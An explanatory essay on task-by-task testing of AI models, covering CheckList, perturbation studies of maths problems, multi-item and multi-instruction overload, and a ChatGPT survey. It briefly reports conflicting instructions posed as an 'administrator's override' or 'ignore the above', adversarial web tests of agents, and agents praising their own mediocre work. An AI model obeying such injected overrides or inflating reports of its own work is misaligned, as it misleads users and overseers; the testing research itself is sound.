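# Testing generative AI task by task to find where it fails

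## What task-by-task testing is and the terms it uses

In task-by-task testing, a tester gives a generative AI model many separate jobs, such as summarising a report or sorting expenses, and records how well the model does each one. The tester may also combine the results into a single score, but the main purpose is to find where the model fails. Researchers first ran these tests on systems built for one purpose, and later on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

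A generative language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces new text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its many internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time. Developers do not write rules for summarising or bookkeeping into the model. Both abilities come from the same training, and developers cannot tell from the code which jobs the model will do badly, so they have to try it on those jobs to find out.

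### The basic terms

Suppose an office wants a model to write the minutes of its meetings. A *task* is a kind of work with a recognisable goal, such as writing minutes from a transcript. An *instance* is one concrete example of a task with its own input, such as writing the minutes of Tuesday's budget meeting from its transcript. Early in that meeting the staff agree to send a report on 3 March, and twenty minutes later they move the date to 10 March. An instance is used as a *probe* when a tester gives it to a model to learn whether the model fails on it. This one makes a good probe because a careless writer would put down 3 March.

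If the model does write 3 March, that is a single failure. A *failure mode* is a way of going wrong that recurs across instances and that a tester can describe in general terms, such as "records a decision that the meeting later reversed". Identifying failure modes from single failures takes work, because one wrong answer can have several causes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to diagnose about 7,000 wrong answers, sampled from the output of 83 models on 35 datasets, and sorted the diagnoses into 17 categories. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the request had asked for, which in the office might mean minutes that don't list who has to do what.

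A *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. Graders often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria or levels. A rubric for meeting minutes might require them to list every decision, the person responsible and the final date.

An *agent* is a model that works in steps and can use tools such as files, code and a browser. A minute-writing agent could find the transcript in a shared folder, look up who attended, save the minutes as a document and email them round. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions. If the email never goes out, the fault may be in the harness. As the AI company Anthropic explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

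Writers on the subject use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic calls a single test case a "task". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, prefers "test item" in its guidance for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Readers of a headline about "500 tasks" therefore have to check whether it means 500 kinds of work or 500 examples of one kind.

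### What an average leaves out

An *aggregate score* is one number that averages results over many tasks or instances. For example, suppose two models attempt ten office tasks with 100 instances each. The even model gets 90 instances right on every task. The uneven model gets everything right on nine tasks and everything wrong on the tenth, meeting minutes. Both get 900 of 1,000 instances right, so both score 90%.

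For an office that only wants minutes, the even model would be right nine times in ten and the uneven model would always be wrong. The uneven model would be perfect for an office that never needs minutes. A user's success rate is a weighted sum of the model's accuracy on each task, where each weight is the share of the user's work that falls on that task. If half of an office's requests are for minutes, the uneven model's success rate there is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 100% = 50%. Its advertised 90% is correct only for a user who spends a tenth of their requests on minutes.

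The two models also require different precautions. The even model's errors could be anywhere, so someone has to check all of its work. If an office knows that the uneven model gets minutes wrong, it can give that task to a person and check the rest less closely; otherwise it will send out wrong minutes every week.

A few probes are enough to tell these two models apart. If a tester tries five instances of each task, the even model has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of failing all five sets of minutes. But five instances are much too few for finer distinctions. The even model passes all five instances of any given task 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so five passes do not show that a task is safe.

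Real models are usually less lopsided than this, at least across broad subject areas. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Olmo 3 families on about 33,000 English questions. Among pairs of models with similar total scores, the median difference in accuracy was 1.24 percentage points overall and 4.7 points within subject areas. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. But the science score is an average over many kinds of question, so failure on one narrow kind would not show up in these figures. Researchers use the word *jaggedness* for strong performance on some tasks alongside failure on others that look similar or easier to people. The word comes from the "jagged frontier" of a 2023 experiment with management consultants.

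Could a better summary number solve the problem? Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose one called Harmony, which measures how evenly a model's performance spreads over the parts of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method). Each part *i* receives a weight

p_i ∝ w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

where w_i is the part's share of the questions, a_i is the model's accuracy on it, μ is the overall accuracy, and b is a scale that depends on how far the accuracies spread, with a minimum of 0.02. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, Harmony is their Shannon entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of parts, which gives a figure between 0 and 1.

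In the ten-task example, the even model has a Harmony of 1. For the uneven model, the weight of the failed task falls to almost zero and the other nine tasks share the rest equally, so Harmony is log 9 / log 10, or about 0.95. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to flag benchmarks whose averages misrepresent broad competence, and it varied widely across the 19 benchmarks they examined. But a Harmony of 0.95 would worry nobody, so the office would need the ten separate scores to learn that the model fails on the minutes.

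### Three aims that need different tests

People test models to rank them, find their failures, or estimate how often they will fail in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide on the purpose first, because every later choice depends on it.

A ranking needs questions that separate the models, so a question that every model gets wrong adds nothing to it. For finding failures, though, that question is about the most valuable kind. Rankings can also work with few questions. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) used 18 models and a pool of 2,664 test items. Choosing 50 items by the type of failure they exposed gave a rank agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for 50 random items. Fifty items may be enough to show which model is better overall, but they leave most of the places where a model could fail untested.

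Failure-hunting tests give poor estimates of everyday failure rates because testers choose inputs for their difficulty. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes tests of language agents in artificial miniature internets, under both standard and adversarial conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 65.1% under standard conditions and 18.2% under adversarial ones. OpenAI's older o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 16.7 points to 1.5. Neither figure for GPT-5 tells a user how often it will be wrong next week, because that depends on how often the user's searches turn up misleading material.

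In a pilot evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), deliberate attacks did not reliably give an upper limit on an application's risk. NIST tested each of three applications with a prepared list of prompts, with people trying to break it, and with people using it more or less normally. It scored the risk out of 10, where higher is worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in normal use. Attacks produced the highest score for a travel planner, and normal use produced the highest for an application that had to avoid television spoilers. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the prepared lists were short (eight prompts for the meal planner) and the scores combine several kinds of judgement. But the order of the three methods was different for each application, which makes it hard to predict the result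 of one method from the result of another.

Searching for failures also turns up more false weak spots as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every task, and a tester runs it on 1,000 tasks with five instances of each. About eight or nine tasks will show three or more failures out of five by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, address this by checking whether a proposed pattern explains the errors better than decoys do. The decoys are shuffled properties of the test inputs, which cannot really explain the errors. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups of inputs with high error rates, but the decoy method confirmed no pattern among the properties they tested. A suspected weak spot needs retesting on fresh instances before anyone acts on it.

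### From software testing to general-purpose models

Software engineers debated the same conflict of aims long before language models. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish "debug testing", which looks for defects to remove, from "operational testing", which runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in use. Debug testing can find many faults that rarely matter in use, and fixing them all may barely improve reliability. Operational testing gives an unbiased estimate of reliability but is slow to find rare faults. For example, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. Frankl and colleagues found that the better method depended on the case.

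Much of this work treats the program as a black box, meaning that the tester looks only at its inputs and outputs. It also relies on a specification. In Frankl and colleagues' model, a program fails on an input when the specification does not allow its output, and the same input always gives the same output. Both assumptions fit a payroll program but fit the minute-writing model badly, since nobody can list every acceptable set of minutes for Tuesday's meeting and the model may write different minutes each time.

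Single-purpose language systems were somewhere in between. A program that labels customer reviews as positive or negative has one job and a short list of possible answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted black-box testing to such systems with a method called CheckList. General-purpose models have no fixed job. The same model may write meeting minutes and translate a lease, and its developer will learn of many uses only after release. NIST began testing AI in the late 1960s with fingerprint identification, a single well-defined task. It now acknowledges that even with great effort it cannot address each potential application and setting individually, so someone has to choose which tasks to test.

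### A ready-made list of work

One solution is to use an existing list. The US Department of Labor sponsors the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public catalogue of occupations. It has 1,016 occupational titles and holds data on 923 of them, including the skills each occupation requires and the tasks its workers do. Several research teams have drawn their test tasks from it.

The current version, from August 2026, contains 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Statements* page, a task counts as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. The catalogue also groups the statements into more than 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 325 broader ones, and finally into 41 broader still.

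O*NET includes minute-writing in a task statement for secretaries and administrative assistants: "Compose, type, and distribute meeting notes, routine correspondence, or reports". This statement covers at least three tasks, and a model could be good at letters and bad at meeting notes. O*NET also lists related tasks in 13 other occupations, from payroll clerks to patient representatives, so a count of failed statements can include the same weakness many times.

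The catalogue has other limits because it is meant to describe paid work in the United States. It leaves out homework and private letters, and many of its entries, such as mending library books with tape, are beyond any program that only produces text. Sampling every statement equally gives wide coverage, which helps testers find failures, but the resulting average is not a failure rate in use, because people do not ask models for help with all 18,838 things equally often. The catalogue does include ratings of how often workers perform each task, and according to O*NET's *What's New?* page, the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations. However, those ratings do not measure how often workers give a task to a model.

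### Who or what does the grading

Once a model has produced its minutes, a human expert, a fixed program or another model can judge them.

Testers usually check the other two against human experts. The main weakness of experts is the cost of their time. If an experienced secretary needs ten minutes to compare one set of meeting minutes with its transcript, 1,000 instances take about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and the secretary must start again for the next model. Experts also disagree with one another, especially over long or open-ended outputs.

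A fixed program is fast and cheap and returns the same result every time, but it is rigid. A program that searches the minutes for "10 March" will reject "the tenth of March" and accept a sentence saying that the staff decided against 10 March. Such errors can badly distort results. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. One of the company's researchers then found, among other problems, that the grader penalised the answer "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because both changed, it is unclear how much of the 53-point rise came from the grading alone, but most of the failures in the first score were due to the test or the harness rather than the model.

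A second model can apply a rubric to free-form text and will accept "the tenth of March", but its mistakes can be as fluent as those of the model it grades. Anthropic has observed that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A grader can also be far off when it reads an account of an action without checking whether the action took place. In 630 records of attacks on agents, Saban found that the success rate according to a model grader differed from the rate in actual execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends comparing a model grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The secretary would mark perhaps fifty sets of minutes by hand, including some with reversed decisions, and let the model grade the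 rest only if its verdicts on that sample mostly matched the secretary's.

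## CheckList: testing one language ability at a time

In 2020 researchers usually judged a language system by training it on most of a dataset and measuring its accuracy on the rest. By that standard some systems already matched people. Ribeiro and colleagues distrusted these results because the test examples tend to share the quirks of the training examples, so a system that has only learned the quirks does well on both. In their method, CheckList, testers write batches of simple inputs that each require one language ability and count how often the system gets them wrong.

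The systems they tested each did one job. Some labelled a text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use this kind of labelling, called sentiment analysis, to sort reviews and tweets. Others decided whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and one answered questions about a short passage.

### The grid and its three types of test

CheckList is a grid with language abilities as rows and types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least ten abilities, including vocabulary, negation, the names of people and places, the order of events, coreference (working out whom "he" or "her" refers to) and logical consistency. Testers try to write at least one test for each cell, but some cells stay empty because not every type of test suits every ability.

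The first column holds *minimum functionality tests*, sets of simple examples with known right answers. To test negation in a sentiment system, a tester can start from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the first gap takes "didn't" or "can't say I", the second "love" or "like", and the third "food", "flight" or "service". A program then combines the words into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All twelve are negative, so the tester needs to choose the label only once. Longer word lists give hundreds of sentences. The CheckList software also uses a language model to suggest words for the gaps, which was an early step towards generating whole tests automatically.

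An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. This kind of controlled change is called a *perturbation*. For example, the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a real tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. The sentiment should not change. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the system's label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

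In a *directional expectation test*, the tester changes the input in a way that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline should not make the sentiment score more positive. The system fails if the score rises by more than 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same system, so testers can run them on thousands of real messages that no one has labelled.

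### Failure rates in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and again in April 2020, with similar results. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them further on film reviews. On such reviews, BERT's ordinary accuracy was 92.7% and RoBERTa's was 94.8%. Google's service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from the negation template. The table gives failure rates (%) for some of the other sentiment tests.

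| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative short sentence | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Place name swapped | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Opinion changed over time ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | Minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
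| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Question answered "No" ("Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No.") | Minimum functionality | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Microsoft's service almost never misread an added insult but always misread a negation at the end of a sentence. The two research models beat the commercial services on most tests, even though the services' makers advertised them for social media and the research models were trained on film reviews. The exception was plainly neutral sentences, where BERT failed 94.6% of the tests because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

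BERT and RoBERTa had ordinary accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3% on question matching, so a leaderboard would have shown them as nearly equal. One test paired questions about someone's life before becoming an agent with questions about their life afterward. BERT wrongly called every pair a match, while RoBERTa got every pair right. But RoBERTa failed every pair of two other kinds. It treated "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions, and "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same one. Random guessing would have failed only about half of these pairs, so RoBERTa must have been following a consistent but wrong rule.

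The question-answering model scored 93.2 out of 100 on its standard benchmark. When a passage said that a man was not a doctor but a woman was, and the model was asked who the doctor was, it picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it was wrong 3.2% of the time. The commercial sentiment services passed a simple fairness test, always rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing shows only that a system is not unfair enough to fail a very easy test.

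### Did the grid help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and added new examples whenever a customer reported a fault. Using the grid, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some covered things the researchers had not considered, including hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints like "I wish it was good". The team found many faults it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. This is weak evidence on its own, because the study had no comparison group or published count of the faults, and the lead researcher also worked at Microsoft.

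The second study was a controlled comparison in which eighteen people with some experience of language technology each spent two hours testing the BERT question-matching model. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list plus the template software. The table gives averages per person. A "serious fault" is one the participant rated at least 3 on a 5-point scale, meaning worth investigating and fixing.

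| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of abilities, which raised the number of serious faults found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates multiplied the examples by forty but added less than one more fault, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the faults they found themselves, but a new rater got nearly identical totals. For anyone planning a test, the easiest part of CheckList to copy is a written list of abilities to work through.

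### Changing one thing in a maths problem

The figures above describe single-purpose systems from 2019 and 2020 and are now out of date. But the method also works on general-purpose models. Testers change one thing about a problem, keep the rest the same, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) starts from 100 grade-school maths problems. A language model wrote variants of each problem in seven families, at up to five levels of severity. Six families leave the right answer unchanged: rewording, typos, new layout, irrelevant sentences, padding, and extra instructions that conflict with the problem. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model being tested should decline or point out what is wrong. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 variants.

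The four models date from 2024 and 2025. On the original problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 89%, and Microsoft's small open-weight Phi-4-mini 72%. Golsefid's *collapse point* is the lowest level of severity at which a model loses more than a fifth of its own starting accuracy:

collapse point = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 × acc(L_0)}

acc(L_k) is accuracy at level k, and L_0 is the original problem. The threshold is 78% for o4-mini and 58% for Phi-4-mini, so a strong model can be compared with a weak one.

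No model collapsed at any level of rewording or new layout. Only Phi-4-mini collapsed with typos, at level 2. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed with irrelevant sentences, at level 1, and with padding, at level 3, although Phi-4-mini was much weaker on the original problems. The scores on the original problems would not have shown that users with messy spelling should avoid Phi-4-mini, or that users with long-winded documents should avoid GPT-4o mini.

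All four models collapsed when extra instructions conflicted with the problem. GPT-4o mini did so at level 2, where the added text only hinted at using the wrong operation. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse until level 5, where the text was presented as an administrator's override. Counting these results as failures assumes that the model should ignore the extra instructions. If a user adds "ignore the above" to a request, one could argue that a model that obeys is following instructions. Every invariance test similarly assumes that the change should not matter, and this assumption is much safer for typos than for commands.

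The models' handling of unanswerable problems depended on why there was no answer. They recognised that information was missing 92–95% of the time and that evidence was fabricated 78–90% of the time. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini noticed it only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at maths, noticed it 47% of the time. Golsefid's prompt told every model to give a final number, which may have encouraged them to answer impossible problems, but they still usually declined when information was missing. A more serious weakness of the study is that GPT-4o mini graded these responses, and Golsefid has not yet compared its grades with human ones.

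Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made even smaller changes to their test problem. In its basic form, a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They varied only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below, and gave each version to a model at least 30 times.

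The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always wrong with one pair of numbers and almost always right with another, so its 48% average over four pairs was far from its accuracy on either. To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1. Models that had failed the original problem did well on these questions, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add one and keep track of who was a girl, but they seem to have had trouble combining these steps.

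Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers in the problem. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) averaged 58.8%, compared with 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three versions and varied much less.

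Later models may have seen the problem during training. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved it nearly every time but performed poorly on a similar, unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. When the researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original, it showed the same pattern. This shows that leaked test problems can produce such a result, though not that they did so for Claude, and one month is a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training. The researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so it is unclear how much everyday work would expose similar weaknesses.

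### Many items in one request

A tester can also vary the amount of work in a single request. For example, a user might paste in 200 film reviews and ask how many are positive. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on eight tasks of this sort, such as counting positive reviews, identifying languages and adding up the answers to small sums. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first gave every model each item by itself and kept only the items that all the models got right, so any later failure came from handling the items together.

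For seven of the eight tasks, the models gave the exact total more than 60% of the time when there were fewer than 50 items. Every model got noticeably worse above 200 items. At 1,000 items no model was right more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 none reached 20%.

More items also mean a longer text, and earlier research had blamed length for failures like these. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues padded each item with filler such as "The grass is green", raising the average length from 136 to 326 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). For the same number of items, success rates stayed about the same. The filler may have been too easy to skip, since it was marked as irrelevant, but the researchers also compared batches of naturally long items with batches of naturally short ones. Over all the data, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and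 −0.37 with total length. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. A user with 1,000 short reviews therefore can't assume that a model will handle them well just because they fit within its length limit.

The scoring may make the collapse look more sudden than it is. If a model is right on 99.9% of items and its errors are independent, it will get all of 1,000 items right only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), though errors in a count can sometimes cancel out. A model can therefore get the total wrong on a large batch even if its accuracy per item stays constant. In another version of the experiment, the models had to list an answer for every item, and their results differed widely. When Grok 4 Fast made any errors in a batch, it made 117 on average, which is almost 6% of even the largest batch. It had got all of those items right individually,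 so its accuracy per item had clearly dropped. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 errors in such batches, which may just reflect a small, steady error rate.

Users got little warning. The models left out some items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those. Chen and colleagues did not let the models use tools. An agent that writes a short program to do the counting, or goes through the reviews in small groups, might avoid much of the problem.

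### Many instructions in one request

A request can also overload a model with rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews earlier attempts to measure this and argues that most of them fail to separate two effects of extra rules, which give a model more to remember but can also make the task itself harder. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when it had five other style rules to follow. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from forgetting and how much from the difficulty of satisfying six rules at once.

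All-or-nothing scoring causes problems here too. In another experiment in Kutomanov's review, GPT-4o followed each of ten instructions 85% of the time on average, but followed all ten in only 21% of its answers. That is close to what independent errors would produce (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%). The choice of grader mattered even more, since a model grader judged that 66% of the answers met every instruction, compared with the 21% found by a program.

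Kutomanov's own test uses rules that cannot interfere with one another. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. Across 642,430 checks, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When words to replace filled as much of the text as possible, the limit fell to 18 or 19. Replacing words in meaningless text is very different from following an office style guide, and Kutomanov has tested only one model so far.

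### Choosing probes from how developers train models

CheckList's grid covers abilities that people want a system to have, so it is unlikely to lead anyone to test whether a model counts 30 letters more reliably than 29. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived that test from a theory. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of internet text, so its mistakes should lean towards text that is common on the internet. The number 30 appears there much more often than 29, and GPT-4 answered 30 when given a list of 29 letters to count.

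The argument uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for an input means maximising

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a simple cipher where each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, exactly one message fits each coded text, so the first factor alone should determine the answer, however common the message is. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several messages keep some probability. Suppose "owl" fits the coded letters ten times better than "own", but "own" is a thousand times more likely at that point in the sentence. Then "own" comes out a hundred times more likely overall. GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

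McCoy and colleagues made three predictions. Models should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. Unlikely inputs should also cause trouble, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in versions from June 2023. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 82% (shift of 1), 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
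| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Join one letter from each word | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (jumbled words) |
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (jumbled words) |

Complexity doesn't easily explain the first row, because a shift of 2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 handled fairly well. One of them, a shift of 1, is the textbook example, and Julius Caesar used the other, a shift of 3. The researchers also checked a case where the theory predicts no difference. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82% and 80%).

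GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers examined. They used this public text because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so their estimates of how common each shift is in that data may be inaccurate.

The theory is that some inputs are harder for a model than others, not that any are impossible, so higher scores from a later model don't count against it. Evidence against it would be a model that still makes mistakes but makes them equally often on likely and unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, looked for this pattern in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and did not find it. The new model was far better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92%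 for the most likely.

o1-preview still did worse on rare versions of some tasks, but the difference in accuracy became clear only when the researchers made the tests harder. When they had it sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical than in reverse order. With less likely messages, it did better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12. It scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, which left almost no room for a difference in accuracy, but it used far more tokens of hidden working on the second letters. A tester with a theory can thus keep making harder tests as models improve, and can compare token use when accuracy no longer shows a difference.

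### Would real users ever meet these failures?

A critic could say that nobody writes sentences like CheckList's "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" or asks a chatbot to undo a shift of 12. If so, models' failures on such inputs do no harm.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that 18% of the sentences in the film-review test data contained some form of negation, and that BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. Its errors on them therefore came to about 1.5% of all sentences (0.18 × 8.5%). Yet BERT failed 84.8% of the artificial sentences with a negation at the end. Such sentences must be rare in film reviews, or BERT must handle them better there, so the critic is largely right about film reviews.

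The critic may be wrong about other users, who may send a different mix of inputs. An airline that asks passengers whether the flight was better than they had feared will get many replies with a negation at the end. The objection also doesn't apply to every test. The invariance tests used real tweets, and a tweet about Canada is as natural as one about Cuba, but Google's service changed its prediction on 20.8% of such pairs. Counting the positive reviews in a long list is also a task that people actually want done.

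Artificial inputs also help testers find causes. McCoy and colleagues point out that the obvious way to test decoding is to encode many ordinary sentences. Such a sample contains few unlikely sentences, so a model could pass despite a serious weakness. Once testers know the weakness, they can work out where it might matter in ordinary use. A model that turns "owl" into "own" might also replace an unusual surname in a meeting transcript with a more familiar one. McCoy and colleagues did not test this, and their cipher results can't show how often it would happen. To find out, an office could take fifty real transcripts that contain unusual surnames and check whether the minutes give each name correctly.

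## ChatGPT on 25 language tasks

CheckList was designed to test systems that each performed one task. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could test a single model on all the labelled datasets they had built for such systems. In the paper *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) did this for 25 tasks and compared the chatbot with the best specialised system on each.

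### How the survey worked

Nine of the tasks are *semantic*, meaning that the answer follows from what the text says. They include solving maths word problems, working out what a word means in a given sentence, and deciding whether one passage implies another. The other 16 are *pragmatic*, meaning that they require knowledge beyond the literal text. They include detecting spam, sarcasm, aggression and emotion, and many involve judging how readers will take the text. Two tasks are in Polish and the rest are in English.

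OpenAI did not yet offer a paid programming interface for ChatGPT, so the team adapted unofficial software that sent prompts from up to 20 accounts and eventually handled 2,000 to 3,000 prompts a day. A typical prompt gave an instruction, the permitted answers and a text. Because the answers were labels, numbers or a few words, a program could grade them by comparing them with the dataset's labels, whereas open-ended work needs expert graders. The team corrected slips such as "negaitiv" by hand. It left out answers that were not on the list, such as the emotion "determination" for "I will do what I must", but no task had more than 28 of these. The team analysed more than 49,000 responses, about 35,000 of them in the main comparison.

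The specialised systems had mostly learned their one task from labelled examples. Kocoń and colleagues ran such a system themselves for 14 tasks and used published scores for the other 11.

### The loss measure

Most of the scores are macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision *p* (the share of the system's uses of the label that are right) and recall *r* (the share of true cases that it finds) as 2pr/(p + r). Macro-F1 is the average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Kocoń and colleagues then express ChatGPT's shortfall as a share of the specialised system's score:

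loss = 100% × (specialised − ChatGPT) / specialised

On the implication task, TextEntail, the loss is 100% × (92.10 − 88.09) / 92.10 = 4.35%. On GoEmo, where the task is to identify the emotions in Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, it is 100% × (52.75 − 25.55) / 52.75 = 51.56%. The table shows these and some other results.

| Task | ChatGPT | Specialised system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
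| Does one passage imply another? | 88.1 | 92.1 | 4.4% |
| Aggressive comments | 69.1 | 74.5 | 7.2% |
| Word senses | 73.3 | 83.2 | 11.9% |
| Maths word problems | 71.4 | 83.2 | 14.2% |
| Spam | 82.7 | 99.4 | 16.9% |
| Questions about a passage | 69.2 | 90.8 | 23.7% |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 44.1 | 76.4 | 42.3% |
| Choosing an emoji for a tweet | 18.2 | 32.2 | 43.5% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 25.6 | 52.8 | 51.6% |

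ChatGPT trailed the specialised system on all 25 tasks, with an average loss of 25.5%. Without the eight emotion-related tasks, the average loss was 12.8%. The smallest gap, on TextEntail, could be due to chance, since that task has only 277 pairs of passages and ChatGPT's score has a margin of error of about four points.

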